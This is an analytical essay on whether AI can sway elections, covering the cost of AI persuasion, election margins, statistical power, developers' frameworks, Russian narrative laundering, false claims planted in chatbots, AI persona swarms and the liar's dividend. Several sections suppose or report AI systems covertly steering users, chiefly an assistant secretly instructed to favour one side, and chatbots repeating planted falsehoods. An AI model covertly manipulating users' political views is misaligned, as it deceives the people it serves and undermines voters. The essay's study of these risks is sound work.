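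An operation that already pays staff to hold conversations might persuade two to three times as many people per dollar by switching to AI. At Russian troll-farm rates, a 14-minute conversation costs between $0.33 and $2.22 in wages. Finding someone on Meta who will talk unpaid costs another $3.63, which the operation would still have to spend if it used AI. Replacing the worker therefore reduces the cost of a conversation by only 7% to 37%. AI would also be more persuasive than most of these workers. Even when researchers limited it to human speed, it was about twice as persuasive as laypeople. The estimate assumes that troll-farm workers are about as persuasive as laypeople and handle one conversation at a time.

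### Does exposure matter more than persuasiveness?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that an ordinary message with a huge audience generally has more impact than a very persuasive one with a typical audience. For example, the cost model treats a conversation as 100 times as persuasive as one view of a YouTube ad (5 percentage points versus 0.05). But only 0.9% of the people who saw the invitation to talk did so for at least two messages, so showing the invitation to 10,000 people would persuade about 4.4 of them, while showing the ad to the same number would persuade five.

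But popular content may be less persuasive. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012) examined 400 video ads for products in experiments that showed some people an ad and others a placebo. The ads with more views did less to make people want to buy. An operation that chases shares may therefore produce posts that entertain people without persuading them. Still, a message with a hundred times the usual audience would persuade more people than a typical one unless it was at least 99% less persuasive per viewer.

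The best reply to the exposure argument is that a chatbot is more persuasive than a post and, unlike a post, may be something people seek out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. If people got into the habit of asking a chatbot about politics, whoever controlled it would no longer have to pay $2 or $3 to start each conversation.

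For an outsider who has to start the conversation, though, the greater persuasiveness comes with less exposure, because a conversation takes far more effort than a glance at a post. In the *Science* paper on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. The choice of strategy mattered little in the petition experiments, so they also suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people to engage at all. The exposure argument therefore still holds for most covert operations, and it is weakest for an actor that already has people talking to its chatbot.

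### Who gains most?

**Small actors** gain the most capacity to produce content. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help lower-capacity actors in particular, by making it easier to produce content and monitor what people say online. But small groups usually also lack an audience, and they don't get one just because AI makes writing easier.

**Rich states** save more money in total but gain less in proportion, since they were already producing plenty. Their wealth also buys little advantage in the technology. Musser calculated that training a propaganda model from scratch for $4.6 million would become cheaper than adapting an open model for $600 only after about 410 million posts. Musser also suggests that a state bureaucracy that rewards departments for having more staff could discourage them from using AI, while private firms that sell influence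 have good reason to cut costs. A rich state's real advantage is that it can pay for reach, including broadcasters, advertising and large networks of accounts.

**Domestic groups** are probably best placed to use AI to change opinions. A party, union or campaigning organisation may already have a mailing list and supporters who trust it, so it has already paid for much of its reach. It can also text voters and buy ads under its own name, which a foreign operation generally can't. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that political advertisers spent $1.9 billion online in the 2024 American election cycle, and argues that cheap chatbots could help poorly funded campaigns compete. They could help a campaign that has people to talk to, but a well-funded rival can buy the same chatbot and also outbid that campaign for attention.

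When both sides have equally good AI, the companies that supply it may gain influence instead. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Nyhan and colleagues similarly worry that governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the models. Neither suppliers nor governments would have to pay to recruit an audience. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that hidden arguments from an everyday assistant had only about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

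## How large would an effect have to be to matter?

A tenth of a large effect can still decide an election if the result is close enough. Official counts show that very few votes decided some recent contests.

| Contest | Votes counted | Winner's lead (votes) | Lead (points) | Switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, US president, 2000 | 6.0 million | 537 | 0.01 | 269 |
| Michigan, US president, 2016 | 4.8 million | 10,704 | 0.2 | 5,400 |
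| Wisconsin, US president, 2016 | 3.0 million | 22,748 | 0.8 | 11,400 |
| Pennsylvania, US president, 2016 | 6.2 million | 44,292 | 0.7 | 22,100 |
| Moldova, referendum on joining the EU, 2024 | 1.5 million | about 10,600 | 0.7 | 5,300 |
| Poland, presidential run-off, 2025 | 20.8 million | 369,591 | 1.8 | 184,800 |

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so reversing a result takes switches by just over half as many voters as the lead. Persuading a supporter to vote instead of staying at home adds only one vote, so it would take about twice as many of these voters. In Florida, a switch by one voter in every 22,000 could have changed who became president. Clinton needed all three of the 2016 states, which would have taken about 38,900 switches, or one voter in every 360 in those states. The Polish result was also close by ordinary standards, but reversing it would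 have taken almost 185,000 switches.

How persuasive an operation has to be depends on how many people it influences:

*effect needed = margin × number of voters ÷ (2 × number of people reached)*

In a hypothetical election with 5 million voters and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, or 25,000 votes, about 12,500 voters would have to switch from the winner to the runner-up to change the result. An operation that reached every voter would need an average effect of 0.25 percentage points, while one that reached 100,000 people would need 12.5 points.

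### Open conversations with voters

Suppose an operation texts voters an invitation to talk with an AI that openly argues for one side. The overt conversation about universal basic income (UBI) moved people by 21 percentage points. If a third of that effect lasts until the vote, as a third did for over a month in the election experiments, each conversation moves a voter by an average of 7 points. The operation then needs about 180,000 completed conversations.

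In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed for a long conversation. At 15%, about one contact in 400 leads to a completed conversation, so 180,000 conversations would take about 70 million contacts, or 14 times the electorate. Texting every voter once would produce about 12,750 conversations and 890 lasting switches, or 7% of the number needed.

These assumptions might understate the operation's effect. If it held its conversations in the last few days before the election and none of the effect faded, it would need 23 million contacts. If the effect faded but everyone who replied was persuaded as much as those who stayed in the conversation, it would need 10.5 million. If none of the effect faded and everyone who replied was persuaded that much, it would need 3.5 million, the only one of these figures smaller than the electorate.

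But 21 points is generous for an election. A conversation gained an American presidential candidate only about 2 points, which would make these totals about ten times larger. The operation would also waste many conversations on people who already agreed with it, unless it knew whom to contact.

The operation would run out of willing voters before it ran out of money. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid to recruit people through Meta, 180,000 conversations would cost roughly half a million dollars.

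### A quietly biased assistant

The owner of a widely used AI assistant doesn't have to recruit an audience. Suppose that 2 million of the 5 million voters use the same assistant, and its owner secretly instructs it to favour one side. In the stealth experiment, a hidden instruction moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point. The same effect on 2 million voters would switch 20,000 votes, well over the 12,500 needed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* acknowledges that effects of this size "could matter in a close election".

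The estimate is very uncertain, though. Its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which for 2 million voters means from 32,000 switches in the wrong direction to 74,000 in the intended one. If the instruction had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about 22% of the time.

The researchers' three-question scale measured the effect more precisely and gives a somewhat larger figure. On that scale, the stealth effect was a little under a tenth of the overt effect. A similar fraction of 21 points is about 2 points, or 40,000 switches. That conversion assumes that the number of people who switch between opposition and support is proportional to the size of the shift in attitude, which may not be true.

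The effect would probably also be smaller in an election, partly because the assistant in the experiment argued against whatever each user already believed, so almost everyone had room to move towards its side. If an assistant favoured one candidate, many of its users would already plan to vote for that candidate. If they made up half of its users, a 1-point effect on the other half would produce 10,000 switches, which is no longer enough.

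The assistant would also have fewer chances to bring up an election. The researchers chose UBI as an easy subject, and the assistant raised it in 3.4% of conversations. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the same platform concerned the 2026 midterms, even though the study ran from August to late September of that year. If the effect fell in proportion, 20,000 switches would become about 4,000. Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

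Finally, the 1-point figure treats a survey answer about a policy as a vote in an imaginary referendum. It might be a fair guide to a real referendum on an unfamiliar subject, but an overt conversation had about a tenth as much effect on presidential votes as on support for the payment. If the same ratio held for hidden persuasion, the assistant would produce about 2,000 switches. These reductions overlap, since people's firm views about candidates are one reason an election is harder to influence, so they shouldn't all be multiplied together. But any one of them is enough to bring the total below 12,500.

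### Effects too small for a study to find

An effect big enough to decide a close election can be far too small for an ordinary study to detect. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if there really is one of a given size. When a vote is split about evenly, the number of people required in each of two groups is roughly

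*n = 3.92 ÷ d²*

where *d* is the difference between the groups, written as a fraction. (The 3.92 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% standard for significance, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split.)

| Difference in vote share (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 21 | 90 |
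| 5 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 9,800 |
| 1 | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 157,000 |
| 0.25 | 627,000 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. A study of 180 people could detect the effect of an overt conversation about UBI, but detecting a difference of half a point would take more than 300,000.

The stealth experiment's final comparison included 2,566 people. Its yes-or-no result had a standard error of 1.36 points, which implies 80% power only for effects of about 3.8 points or more. Among 2 million voters, a 3.8-point effect would mean 76,000 switches, six times as many as the example requires. The study of Russian tweets in 2016 could not rule out a gain for Trump of 0.78 points among Twitter users. Acronym's 2020 experiment was large enough to detect differences of well under half a point, but it measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for. All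 of these studies could therefore have missed an effect large enough to decide a close election.

Researchers need fewer people if they ask about voting intentions beforehand. If the earlier answers account for 80% of the variation in the later ones, a study needs about 31,000 people per group to detect a half-point difference, instead of 157,000. The two groups together would still be about 24 times the size of the stealth experiment, and everyone would have to answer two surveys. Because the ballot is secret, researchers would also have to trust people's reports of how they voted.

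A field experiment could not realistically detect the effect of the text messages. Averaged over everyone contacted, the effect in the example is about 0.018 percentage points, and detecting it would take more than 120 million people in each group. But missing an effect that small matters less, because it could change the result only if the vote were nearly tied.

Operators have the same difficulty. An outside group that tries ten versions of a message can't tell which one gains half a point and which gains nothing, so it can't easily improve its methods by trial and error. A company with millions of users could run a large enough experiment, but it would see only users' conversations, not how they voted.

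An attempt to bias a chatbot may be easier to detect than its effect on users. Velez and colleagues point out that an assistant's bias has to appear in its answers, where outsiders can look for it. Auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers had become more political, which wouldn't require 157,000 participants. They could miss a bias that appeared only for certain users, such as those in one state, but they would have more chances to notice if a company slanted answers on many subjects.

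### Rival campaigns and ordinary events

One reply to these calculations is that much larger forces act on every election. In Florida in 2000, a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County probably took more votes from Al Gore than the 537 he lost the state by. A scandal, a change in the economy or ordinary campaigning can move more people than the biased assistant in the example would. An effect of 1 point among the assistant's users amounts to 2 net votes per 100 users. Allcott and colleagues' best estimate of what a party gained from political advertisements on Facebook in 2020 is the same. Both estimates have intervals that include zero.

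Rival campaigns can offset an operation. If a second assistant with 1.5 million users favoured the other side by the same amount, the first one's net gain would fall from 20,000 switches to 5,000. But this protects an election only if the rivals are about equally matched, and they won't organise a response to an operation they haven't noticed.

Ordinary events are as likely to help an operation as to hurt it, so they don't offset it in the same way, but they do make its success a matter of luck. Suppose the polls show a tie, and the final margin usually differs from the polls by about 4 points (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4). An operation that produces 20,000 switches moves the margin by 0.8 points. It changes the winner only if the other side would otherwise have won by less than that, which has a probability of about 8%. If the polls put the other side 8 points ahead, the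 probability falls to about 1%. The campaign that texts every voter once has only about a one in 280 chance of changing the winner, even in a tied race.

An 8% chance of changing the winner would be a serious harm, and a large effect for an instruction that takes almost no effort to write. Across ten tied races with independent results, an operation of this size would be slightly more likely than not to change at least one winner. The effect would be real even though larger forces would make it impossible to pick out of the result afterwards.

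Operators also don't know in advance where a small effect would be decisive. In 2016, Clinton would have won if about 38,900 Trump voters in the right three states had switched to her, but her campaign thought Wisconsin safe enough that she never visited it during the general election. An operator who didn't know which states would be close, and so had to sway the whole country equally, would have needed to switch about 0.38% of all votes, which is more than half a million and 13 times as many.

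This is an obstacle for a foreign group with a limited budget, which has to choose its targets. It matters much less to a company that owns a popular assistant, because one instruction to the assistant can affect every race in the country at once, including whichever ones turn out to be close.

### How developers and regulators define a dangerous level

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". Its models had reached "medium" on persuasion by the time OpenAI stopped testing for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

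In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks subject to the strictest procedures in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework reserves those procedures for risks of severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address the problem through rules against using its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse.

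By that definition, the exclusion is reasonable. Changing 12,500 votes doesn't injure anyone or destroy property. It could bring to power a government that starts a war or wrecks an economy, but many other decisions would come between the votes and the damage. However, the definition leaves out the possibility that a company or a foreign state might choose a country's government, which most people would consider a grave harm. The result would also be hard to remedy, since voters usually have to wait years for another election.

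OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It names harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

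OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after its release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is a good argument, because the danger depends heavily on how many people a model talks to, which no laboratory test can measure. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, so it can't see what an operator does with an open model. Monitoring customers also offers no protection if the company that runs the assistant introduces the bias.

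In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* again, but the plans it described concern monitoring, alignment and security rather than persuasion.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the abilities it tests for. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means beyond what would happen in a world without generative AI, so the threshold concerns what AI adds. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the company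 expects this kind of harm to develop slowly and society to have ways of defending itself.

Google doesn't define "substantially" or "severe" with a number, though it has a way to produce one. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that randomly assign people to an AI instructed to steer them, an AI not explicitly instructed to do so, or a comparison group with no AI, then measure how far their attitudes and behaviour change. The company has not published a result that would count as crossing the threshold.

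The wording also fits the two routes in the example poorly. An overt conversation that moves people by 21 points does change beliefs substantially, but too few voters would agree to have one to decide the election. The biased assistant might change enough votes to decide it even if its average effect per user were too small to call substantial.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they have to judge how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they must reduce it and assess it again. The code therefore lets each company decide how much risk of manipulation is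 acceptable.

None of these documents gives a measurable effect size. That is not unusual for such frameworks, since OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks and weapons also mostly describe what a model could help someone do. But a security team can check whether a model breaks into a hardened network, while two people could disagree about whether the same 1-point shift in opinion is substantial.

It would be hard to choose a numerical limit on a model's political influence. A limit on how far one conversation can move people would be easy to test, but models already on the market shift opinion on some policies by around 20 points, with no sign so far that they have decided an election. A limit on the number of votes changed would be closer to the harm that people fear, but enforcing it would need a test with hundreds of thousands of participants, and the result would change whenever the model gained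 users. A more practical limit would apply to the measured effect of a conversation multiplied by the number of political conversations people have with the model. The developer would recalculate this figure after release. Companies can already count such conversations, as Anthropic did for election-related ones in September 2026.

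## Can an operation do harm without changing many minds?

A limit on how far an AI moves opinion would not cover operations that work in other ways. A covert operator can try to change what people talk about, plant false claims in chatbots' answers, make a fringe view look popular, or leave people unsure what to believe. A study that measures only changes in attitudes and votes could find no effect even if one of these efforts had succeeded.

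### Changing the subject

The best evidence that an operation can change what people discuss comes from Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for the Russian campaign that spread the story about President Zelensky's yachts. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), it has operated since 2023 and probably includes former employees of the troll factory behind the 2016 campaign. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes its activity against those countries in September 2026.

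The campaign uses a method called narrative laundering. The operators invent a story and post it online, for instance in a video or on a fake news site. They then pay influencers to spread it, until real people repeat it without knowing where it came from. The KGB did much the same with its AIDS story.

Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured how much attention 11 of these stories received between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought a luxury such as a Bugatti, a French vineyard or Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and the Zelenskys together before, and it is hard to discuss the jewellery story without saying "Cartier". The researchers therefore traced each story by counting posts on X that named Zelensky or his wife and contained the story's keywords. They compared the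 share of such posts in the four weeks before a story appeared with the share in the week of its release and the four weeks after.

| Share of posts or searches about the Zelenskys | Before release | Change in week of release (points) | Change one week later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X containing a story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 |
| Posts on X accusing them of corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 (could be chance) |
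| Google searches containing a story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 |

Linvill, interviewed for Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), rounds the first increase to 8% of the conversation and says any marketing company would celebrate it. About 75,000 posts a day on X named the Zelenskys, so 7.6% of those posts in an average week would be about 40,000.

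Some of those posts may have mocked or debunked the stories. To check, the researchers had an AI model read a random sample of 40,000 posts and pick out those that accused Zelensky of corruption, leaving out fact-checks. Accusations rose almost as much as the keywords did, so the stories seem to have added to the talk of corruption instead of only replacing other accusations. The model missed about 40% of the posts that human readers counted as accusations, so the true level was probably higher.

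Fake accounts could also have inflated the numbers, but the results were similar or stronger when the researchers removed the fifth of users with the fewest followers. The rise in searches also suggests that real people were curious.

The design assumes that nothing else in the same weeks caused the change. This is easy to accept for the keywords, because there was no other reason for thousands of people to mention Zelensky and a Bugatti. It is less certain for talk of corruption in general, which also rose at times when Storm-1516 had released none of these stories. The operators may also have timed some releases for weeks when corruption was already in the news.

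Each burst was short, and accusations of corruption were back to their usual level a week later. Over the whole 18 months, the 11 stories raised the average by about one percentage point, or a tenth of its usual level. Warren and colleagues suggest that if all of Storm-1516's stories did as well, the campaign influenced 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics over the period. That estimate seems high, because the researchers had picked 11 stories that were closely related and easy to trace, while the others covered many different subjects.

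It is harder to say what this talk achieved. Warren and colleagues argue that politicians may mistake a noisy conversation for their supporters' opinion, and they cite research in which American legislators tended to follow the subjects the public discussed on Twitter. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story when she argued against funding Ukraine, but she already opposed that funding. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, in the middle of the period studied. Republicans had delayed the money for months, partly because of a dispute over the Mexican border, and nobody has shown that the invented stories lengthened the delay. Jamieson's argument about the hacked emails of 2016 leaves a similar gap between the emails' effect on news coverage and any effect on votes.

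The researchers are right that the earlier studies that found no effect may have missed influence that spread indirectly. Eady and colleagues, for example, would have counted someone who heard a Russian story from a friend or a congresswoman as unexposed. The total effect could therefore be larger than those studies suggest, though this gives no reason to think it was large.

AI probably contributed little to the 8%. Warren and colleagues did not compare stories made with and without it, but they cite an analysis of 77 Storm-1516 stories by the French agency VIGINUM. It found that paid influencers did most of the spreading, and it identified no large bot networks. One American influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. The campaign released about 65 known stories in 18 months, fewer than one a week, and a few people could easily invent that many.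 Linvill and Warren had already concluded in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023) that digital technology made this kind of laundering faster, cheaper and larger than it was in Soviet times.

AI wrote filler for DC Weekly, one of the campaign's outlets, and it can now replace an actor in a fake confession. This would let the operators release more stories, but they would still need influencers with large followings to spread them. Ten stories a week about Zelensky's alleged purchases might also mostly compete with one another for attention.

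### Planting claims in chatbots

In a video posted on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and others traced the video to Storm-1516. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated it. A week later, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares (MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026)).

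The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results, though the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. Because the video did contain an accusation, a chatbot that answers "yes" is literally correct, but it misleads the user unless it adds that the accuser was invented.

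Talarico won, but the video may still have lost him votes, and nobody has reported how many voters asked a chatbot about it. Most who asked had presumably heard the rumour already, so any harm the chatbots did would have come from confirming it to people who were trying to check.

The Pravda network, another Russian operation, is apparently aimed at chatbots, though it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was. This group of websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes many of them as AI-generated. The suspected aim is to get false claims into chatbots' training data or into the web pages they look up when they answer. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

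Another study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures. It put 13 questions based on Russian false claims to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution about the claim. Only four answers (1%) used a Pravda site to support a falsehood.

All 34 answers that cited the network were replies to narrow questions, and 20 of them answered questions the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard replies that some real users ask leading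 questions to find support for what they already believe. That is true, but a test made of such questions can't show how often ordinary users see propaganda.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, used far more questions, which software generated from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the propaganda even when the question was about a story the Kremlin was promoting, and the share was lower still for questions based on ordinary news. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) summarises the results.

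Chatbots do much worse when every question concerns a data void. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of two models on claims that Russian sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that named the Russian source or cast doubt on it. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% (about 20% of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

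One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

These results are fairly consistent. Flooding the web with millions of articles has not noticeably changed what chatbots say about the war in general, but a chatbot has a good chance of repeating a false claim when no reliable source has covered the subject. Few people ask about Volnoye, but far more asked about Talarico, whose case was also a data void for the first day.

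A newly invented story always starts with no reliable coverage for people to find. Warren and colleagues traced the stories about Zelensky using words that no reliable source had ever connected with him. Searches for those stories were most common in the week of release, so people tend to look a claim up when reliable coverage is scarcest. Fact-checkers responded to nearly all of the 11 stories, often quickly, so this gap usually closes soon. A planted claim therefore has its best chance of being believed in the first day or two, which matters most just before a vote.

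How much AI adds also depends on where people would otherwise have looked. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise. Overall, the chatbots exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than the search engines did, although AI summaries in search results challenged false claims less often than the chatbots (NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026)). A chatbot may therefore protect someone who would otherwise have used a search engine. The exception is a person who would have noticed that a search result came from a strange website, but who trusts the same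 claim when a chatbot states it in its own words.

### Faking a majority

People judge a view partly by how many others seem to hold it. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants agreed with the group about a third of the time.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI could exploit this tendency on a large scale. Older bot networks could be spotted because they posted the same text repeatedly. The swarms described in the article would consist of AI personas, each with a consistent identity and a memory of past conversations. With little human supervision, they would join real communities, vary what they write and adjust to how people respond.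 To readers, they would look like many independent people who happened to agree. The article is a forecast that draws on earlier research, so its case depends on whether fake majorities influence people who are arguing about politics.

Some experiments suggest that even a faint signal of popularity has an effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) secretly gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. Those comments were eventually rated about 25% higher on average than untouched ones. A single negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. But rating a comment takes little effort, and the readers who voted may not have changed their views on the subject.

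Centola, Becker and colleagues came closer to testing a swarm in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They had small online groups agree on a name for a person in a photograph, then added members who insisted on a different name. When these members made up about a quarter of the group, they could get everyone else to adopt it. An operator would need 20 personas to make up a quarter of a local forum with 60 active members, and one person with AI could plausibly run that many. A national debate with a million participants would take more than 300,000 personas, and the participants would have to notice all of them.

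The experiment also strongly favoured the insistent minority. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned money by matching their partners. A member of a local forum who opposes a new mosque or data centre has reasons for that view, and those reasons remain when 20 strangers disagree.

An operator may have more success aiming a fake crowd at officials who count opinions than at the public. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Internet providers had funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million on the other side. Faking comments on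 this scale was easy even without generative AI. The commission repealed the rule, as it had intended to before the comments arrived, so the case doesn't show that fake comments can change officials' decisions.

AI makes such crowds harder to detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of the comments the government website received, and people Weiss asked to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. He then told the officials and asked them to withdraw the comments. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 letters to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The reply rate for the AI letters was less than two percentage points lower. Legislators who treat their inbox as a sample of local opinion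 could be badly misled, though replying to a letter doesn't mean changing policy.

States have long used the same trick on social media. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, Renée DiResta says that fake likes and shares make a position look more popular than it is and can crowd out genuine discussion. But fake support has no influence if nobody sees it, and none of the AI-assisted networks in the OpenAI and Graphika reports is known to have changed the prevailing opinion in a real community.

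The University of Zurich's test on Reddit shows that AI accounts can take part in a forum for months without its members noticing, but those accounts worked separately. To test the warning about swarms properly, researchers would have to put several coordinated personas into a real discussion, which few universities would allow after the reaction to the Reddit test. The threat is most credible in small communities, because a few dozen accounts are enough to look like a crowd there and outsiders are least likely to be watching.

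### Distrust

Fakes can also do harm when people don't believe them. If everyone knows AI can fabricate a recording, a politician caught on a real one can say it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump said that AI had created the crowd in a genuine photograph of a Kamala Harris rally.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans learned about a real scandal involving a politician. Some of them also saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. This denial raised support for the politician when people had only read about the scandal, but made no clear difference when they had seen a video of it.

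That was reassuring about video, but the researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common. People may now find it easier to believe that a recording is fake, and they can't rely on a chatbot to check. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. But the denial in the experiments also worked on written reports, which people have always been able to invent. Politicians called true stories lies long before AI, so AI adds only the extra support they gain because the excuse has become more plausible. Nobody has measured that for current AI.

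Fakes that carry a news organisation's logo may damage that organisation. A researcher quoted by Oremus and Jiménez, describing the Russian campaign Operation Overload, says that someone fooled by such a video is more likely to doubt the outlet's next one. The campaign also seems intended to waste fact-checkers' time. Easy-to-make fakes help the operator directly here, because each one takes time to investigate even if no ordinary person ever sees it. Limited reach, which holds back most operations, isn't an obstacle when the target is a few dozen fact-checkers whose job is to examine suspected fakes.

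Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that a steady loss of trust is a larger danger than persuasion. Most of his argument concerns ordinary uses of AI by governments, parties and the news media. Many people already expect AI to make these institutions worse. Simon thinks democracy could become more fragile if people come to believe that politicians use AI to rig elections, even if politicians hardly ever do.

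This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than there is against mass persuasion. Trust in governments and the media was falling in many countries before chatbots existed, and Simon does not estimate how much AI has added. He also thinks elected leaders who ignore the law are a bigger problem for democracy than persuasive AI. A loss of trust caused by a newspaper's careless use of AI is also a real harm, but no covert operator is responsible.

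If an operation aims to create distrust, exaggerated warnings help it. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Kremlin campaigns often overstate their own influence, and earlier research has found that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people doubt accurate news and increase support for repressive policies. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) argues that leaders who are too afraid of foreign propaganda may lose faith in their own public. Saying nothing also has drawbacks. X suspended the account that posted the Talarico video because someone had identified the video as a fake, and a chatbot can correct a false story only after somebody has published the correction. A general warning that foreign AI is manipulating voters mostly gives them a reason to doubt everything, so it is more useful to identify a particular fake and give an honest estimate of how many people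 saw it.

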